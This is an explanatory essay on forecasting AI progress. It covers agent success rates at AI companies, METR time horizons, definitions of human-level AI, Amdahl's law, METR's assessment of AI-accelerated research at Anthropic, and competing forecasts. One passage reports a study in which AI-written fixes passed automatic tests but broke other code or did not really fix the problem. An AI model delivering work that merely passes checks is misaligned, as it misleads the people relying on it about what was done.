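AI companies have begun to measure how their own staff use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, covers research tasks that employees delegated to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
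|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the October figures, using range midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, about one eighteenth of the work week reported for METR's tasks.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

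The gap looks even larger at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with the METR horizons expected for the same models. The expected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

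The horizons on the other side of this comparison are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR did not measure them directly, so the factors of 33 and 41 could be well off. A ratio of horizons also makes the difference look bigger than a ratio of success rates would. For OpenAI, the extrapolated 80% horizon is about 6.6 hours. On internal tasks of that length, the curve through OpenAI's October figures gives a success rate of about 33%. That is still seriously short of the 80% the benchmark suggests, but the gap looks much smaller than a factor of 33.

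In September, an earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were failing at about two thirds of delegated tasks that take four to eight hours. Both can be true if agents complete some long tasks but fail at many shorter ones.

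### Why the internal horizons are shorter

METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, and most jobs contain few such tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* gives this lack of realism as its first objection. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* cites a METR study in which maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests, because the code broke something else, ignored the project's conventions or didn't really fix the problem. If maintainers rejected half of all passing work regardless of task length, a system would have to pass every test to reach the 50% success rate that defines its time horizon, so its horizon would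 shrink to almost nothing.

The human hours also aren't equivalent, because METR's testers are new to the project, while OpenAI's researchers know the code and the colleagues who wrote it. If the researchers work three times as fast, a task that takes a METR tester 40 hours would take them about 13, and the eighteenfold gap at 50% would shrink to sixfold. Nobody has measured how much faster OpenAI's researchers are.

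Some delegated tasks may be impossible. For example, a researcher can ask an agent to make a training method work when the method can't. Naam lists this among the objections to his argument. Impossible tasks matter most for the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. METR's tasks are less likely to be impossible, since people have completed many of them.

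OpenAI's success rates also count only work that an agent finishes alone. An agent that needs one correction from a researcher after an hour fails by this standard, even if it saves the researcher most of a day.

These explanations do not remove the shortfall for employers, whose work is also messy and whose staff also know their jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

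The growth rate of the internal horizons depends on the success rate used. Logistic curves fitted to OpenAI's figures put the 50% horizon at about 51 minutes in March and 133 in October, a doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the seven months in its first analysis. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which agrees with Naam's finding that progress at 80% was far slower than forecasts implied. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curves to tasks much shorter than any in the table. The Rundown AI adds that the mix of tasks changed over those months. Part of the growth may therefore come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, or they may have moved on to harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

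## What human limits imply for forecasts of AI

Forecasters usually ask when AI will reach "human level", but the answer depends on which people the machine must match and at which tasks. Current definitions differ so much that a system could meet one years before another.

### Turning "human level" into an event

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on patterns in people's test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that gets all 100 counts as AGI. These are some of the scores they gave two OpenAI models:

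| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| All ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

Speed covers ten skills, including reaction time, reading and moving a pointer, so a model that writes faster than any typist earns only part of the speed score. A model also earns no extra points for surpassing people, so one that proves new theorems gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that is merely good at calculus.

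When AI reaches human level therefore depends on its weakest ability. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 after 29 months, and a straight line through the two totals reaches 100 early in 2029. But a system that can't store new memories can't score above 90, however well it does everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues add that their score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and doesn't directly predict automation.

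ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, which GPT-6 Astra has done only for short games with fixed rules. Knowing all of medicine and law from training would not be enough to meet this definition, but a system that learned them as efficiently as a student could meet it without knowing either beforehand.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

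Requiring AI to pass the 90th percentile in every occupation makes the forecast date later, because the date depends on the last occupation in which AI does so. If AI had a 95% chance of passing the 90th percentile in each of 100 occupations by some year, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 0.6% chance of passing it in all of them. Real occupations have a lot in common, so the true chance would be higher, but still below 95%.

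Leaving out physical work brings forward the forecast date for human-level AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues excludes physical skills.

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement about dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the milestone of AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is about as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give such AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, about two decades earlier than the institute's panel expected. The two groups believe different things about AI. They also answered at different times, the panel in April and May 2026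 and the AI Futures Project in an update published in November.

### How wide the human range is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the least and most intelligent humans are close together on a scale that runs from mice to minds far beyond ours, even though the differences between people look large to us. If so, a steadily improving machine would go from matching the least intelligent humans to matching the most intelligent in very little time, and it would matter less which people a machine has to match.

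AI Impacts looked at how long machines took to cross the range of human skill in several tasks. Chess programs took nearly half a century to go from playing like a human beginner to being able to beat anyone. Draughts took 38 years and Go at least 30. Computers took about 3 years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at recognising objects in ImageNet photographs.

Games are evidence against Bostrom's picture of a narrow human range. A beginner and a chess champion have similar brains, but the champion's tens of thousands of hours of practice make the range of human play wide. The top of that range can still be narrow. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion in October 2015, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. Even the best human play was far below what is possible, since a 2017 version of the program won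 all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

Recent AI systems have caught up with human experts much faster than earlier ones did. Margondai and colleagues find that AI systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it in one or two years. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. The leading models passed the specialists within about a year.

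The time machines take to cross the human range depends on how fast they improve as well as how far they have to go, so these times don't show that the range is narrower in science than in chess. If chess programs had improved ten times as fast, they would have crossed the same distance between beginners and champions in five years. The recent examples also start at "well below expert", which may already be above most people, and they come from tasks with clear answers.

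Whether an AI system outperforms human experts on the same tasks can depend on how much time both are given. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research problems in which agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. Those agents are now old, but the result shows that anyone forecasting when AI will match experts has to specify how much time the experts get.

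### The argument from human limits

Bostrom's argument that machines will far surpass people rests partly on hardware, so it doesn't require the range of human ability to be narrow. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) had already described related advantages. A digital mind could copy itself, transfer skills directly and work without getting bored or tired.

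Neither of them sets the argument out as a list, but it needs four premises:

1. The limit comes from human biology, not from the task.
2. Machines escape it.
3. The limit is what holds performance back.
4. Once it has gone, no other constraint takes over.

If all four are true, machines without the limit will far exceed people.

The hardware figures support this less than they seem to. By Bostrom's numbers, a processor is ten million times as fast as a neuron, yet a language model that writes 100 tokens a second produces bits only about 40 times as fast as an advanced typist. The model needs billions of operations for each token, and a processor takes many clock cycles to do what a network of neurons does between one firing and the next. Forecasters therefore have to check the premises about each limit against how people and machines actually perform.

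### Communication

Nobody knows what holds people to about 10 bits per second, so the claim that this limit is biological is plausible but unproven.

Machines can exchange text, or copies of their weights, much faster than people can talk. How much this helps depends on the work. A mathematician working alone spends little time talking, so faster communication would hardly speed up a proof. A company of 100 people has 4,950 pairs who might need to talk, compared with 45 in a team of ten, and it spends a good part of its working time keeping everyone informed. Machines that share what they know almost instantly could run a large organisation very differently.

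If a manager has to approve what the machines propose, the manager's reading speed of about 238 words per minute then becomes a constraint. Machines can also share only information that at least one of them already has, so sharing can't supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

### Learning speed

It is unclear whether humans or machines are more limited in learning. Children learn more from each word than language models do, but the models can be trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

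The ARC-AGI-3 games and the experiments in TasteVal show that people's lead in learning from little experience is also disappearing in some areas. This is a result of better models. Machines' lack of brains doesn't explain it, because the systems of 2015 also lacked brains and learned far less efficiently.

People can gain only so much experience in a lifetime. This limits them when a problem requires knowledge of both tax law and immunology, since few people have time to master both. It matters less for a chess player who has studied one game for 30 years.

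When nobody has yet answered a question, the speed of learning is limited by how long the relevant events take. If a drug's benefit shows only after five years, no learner can observe it in two. A better learner can use fewer patients or find an early sign that predicts the outcome, but it still has to wait five years at least once to confirm that the sign is reliable.

### Attention and fatigue

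Lapses of attention are only partly biological, since feedback on accuracy almost stopped the decline in attention among the students Robison and colleagues tested. An employer may therefore be able to reduce these lapses without automating the work.

A machine's attention doesn't lapse, but that prevents only the mistakes that inattention causes. In the Swedish screening trial, pairs of radiologists working without AI found 73.8% of cancers. Even a perfect machine would find only about a third more. But a program that missed 1% of cancers would miss about one twenty-sixth as many as the radiologists did. Whether such a program is "far" beyond people therefore depends on whether one counts the cancers found or the cancers missed.

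Some tasks leave no room at all. A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the cleverest machine imaginable could only draw.

Fatigue fits the argument best, because sleep is a biological need that machines don't have. But not needing sleep accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 in a machine's 4.2-fold advantage in available hours. Agents also make more errors in long runs, for reasons unrelated to sleep. And some laboratory work, such as growing cells overnight, takes just as long whether or not the researcher stays awake.

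### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same arithmetic applies to any project:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here *p* is the share of the project's time spent on the part that gets faster, *k* is how many times faster that part gets, and *S* is how many times faster the whole project gets.

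Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 days of thinking and 50 of waiting for experiments. If a machine thinks 1,000 times faster than the people it replaces, the thinking takes 72 minutes. The project still takes a little over 50 days, so it is only about twice as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
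| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once thinking is fast, the share of time spent thinking therefore matters more than the speed of thought. Bostrom calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a person could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. He noted that the physical world would seem extremely slow to such a mind, and expected it to prefer work it could do entirely on computers.

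The law can mislead forecasters because it assumes that the rest of the project stays the same. A better thinker may need fewer experiments. In TasteVal, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results. If a machine cut the 50 days of waiting by the same factor, about 22 would remain, and the project would be 4.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast. The machine could also run experiments side by side or replace some with simulations. The formula leaves out all of these changes, though each has its own limit.

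Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula, which has no fixed ceiling. If thinking and experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of each. Thinking 1,000 times faster then makes research about 32 times faster (√1,000 ≈ 31.6), whereas Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 2. The results differ only because the two formulas assume different things about how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

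### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

AI companies offer a way to check this arithmetic, because their researchers need both ideas and computers to test them on. From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team's evidence included the performance of unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and interviews with roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

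METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check it. But METR reached its own conclusions and had little reason to flatter the company. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic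 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

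If AI doubles the overall pace, it must speed up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has these steps:

- Models improve through better methods and through more training computation. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods have sped up, methods must now advance three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to contribute two thirds, 2.5 times is enough.
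- Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. By the Cobb-Douglas formula, the work must speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace today may take a speed-up of about 10.

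The tenfold speed-up Cotra describes is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. She emphasises that this is very different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, surprisingly close to her estimate.

People are poor judges of their own speed, however. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's systems are far better, so AI surely speeds programmers up now, but the staff's figure of 12 could still be much too high.

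Amdahl's law fits the same observations. If researchers work ten times as fast but methods advance only 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the law implies that thinking and coding used to take between two thirds and three quarters of research time. Even infinitely fast researchers would then speed up the work only 3 or 4 times, and Anthropic would already be near that ceiling. Under Cobb-Douglas there is no ceiling, so progress keeps getting faster as researchers do. One measurement of the present pace isn't enough to determine which of these will happen.

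Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR looked for signs of a ceiling and observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. This is evidence against a ceiling close to the present pace, though readers have to take the most important part of it on trust.

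### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses every human expert. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

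The group sharply shortened its forecasts because of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimates into a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7, which is consistent with taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). They then ask when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

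They used several methods:

| What the method extends into the future | Date |
|---|---|
| Models' skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| The extra speed that each gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

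The update's unanimous forecast is now that this milestone will probably come in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A slowdown is a real possibility. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for the industry to improve its models more slowly.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their recent data, a lot of it from one company. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment influenced them most. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, most of the forecast dates will shift in the same direction.

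The group's previous model also did badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. Such a recent error is a reason to trust the model less, though it underestimated the speed-up.

The group's dates have moved often. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The date changed mainly because of faster growth in METR's time horizons.

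By August the group had become less happy with that measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. The group preferred to extrapolate the trend in how much AI speeds programmers up. A measure in human hours is easy to extrapolate, but a forecaster still has to say what happens when it reaches a given number.

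These forecasts extend measured trends and don't depend on the argument from human limits, so showing that sleep accounts for a factor of only 1.5 doesn't refute them. Human limits enter through the definition of the milestone, which compares whole groups of researchers. Machines with poor long-term memory could meet that milestone if they were fast and numerous enough to compensate, but they would score below 100 on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

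### Who has forecast best so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events. In February they found that the quantities they had forecast were growing at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario therefore predicted faster progress than occurred, but the gap was smaller than many readers had expected.

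Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still predicted too little progress, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

This is a weak reason to suspect that the Forecasting Research Institute's dates of 2047 and 2050 are too late. Forecasting 18 months of benchmark scores is different from forecasting when the last office job will be automated. A group can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about how hard the last jobs will be to automate.

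### Organisations and institutions as the slowest part

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which doesn't rule out enormous effects. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work to suit them.

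Many people who expect superintelligence claim that it will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Amdahl's law shows how strong that objection is. Suppose a drug takes 4 years to discover and 8 years to test. If AI cuts discovery to a month, the drug arrives in about 8 years instead of 12, only about 1.5 times as fast.

Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics' argument is incomplete, because people can change the trials too. If better methods and rules also cut testing to 4 years, the whole process becomes 2.9 times as fast, which no further gain in the speed of discovery could achieve. On this view, institutions often replace human limits as the constraint, and they can change, though usually slowly.

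Kapoor and colleagues also question what the fast trends measure. Most tests of whether AI can improve itself use tasks whose success a program can easily check, and they see a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's estimate for Anthropic also mainly concerns well-defined tasks, so a doubling on those tasks may mean less for research as a whole.

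### How each side can answer the other

People who expect rapid automation can reply that an AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to change how it does research, and that it can train its next model without the clinical trials that slow down medicine. METR also measured how fast the models improved, and that figure already reflects every delay inside the company, from slow meetings to queues for computers. If Anthropic's progress doubled, it did so despite those delays.

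One argument is that AI might weaken institutional bottlenecks, for example by designing better clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues object that this way of thinking often treats superintelligence as all-powerful, so that questions about organisations and rules no longer seem to need an answer. Intelligence can help design a faster trial, but persuading a regulator, a hospital and several thousand patients to take part depends mostly on other things.

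One can also object that the rejected papers show only what those agents could do when the researchers ran the test, and models have been improving very quickly. Companies also don't need agents that can write a whole paper alone. If people choose the questions and AI does most of the rest, research can speed up a great deal even if every fully automated paper still fails. Kapoor and colleagues can answer that the human part will then limit how fast research can go, because choosing questions and judging the work will take up a larger share of the remaining time as the other steps get faster.

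Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find. But the two sides are partly forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will gain certain abilities, first inside AI companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned mostly with the effects on everyone else. A company could automate its own research in 2027 while hospitals in 2030 still work much as they do now.

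They disagree about whether progress on tasks that a program can grade will carry over to open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. The case for a real divide between the two kinds of work will be much stronger if reviewers still reject the papers after another year of rapid gains on benchmarks. If reviewers begin to accept them, that will remove one of the main reasons for doubting the shorter forecasts.
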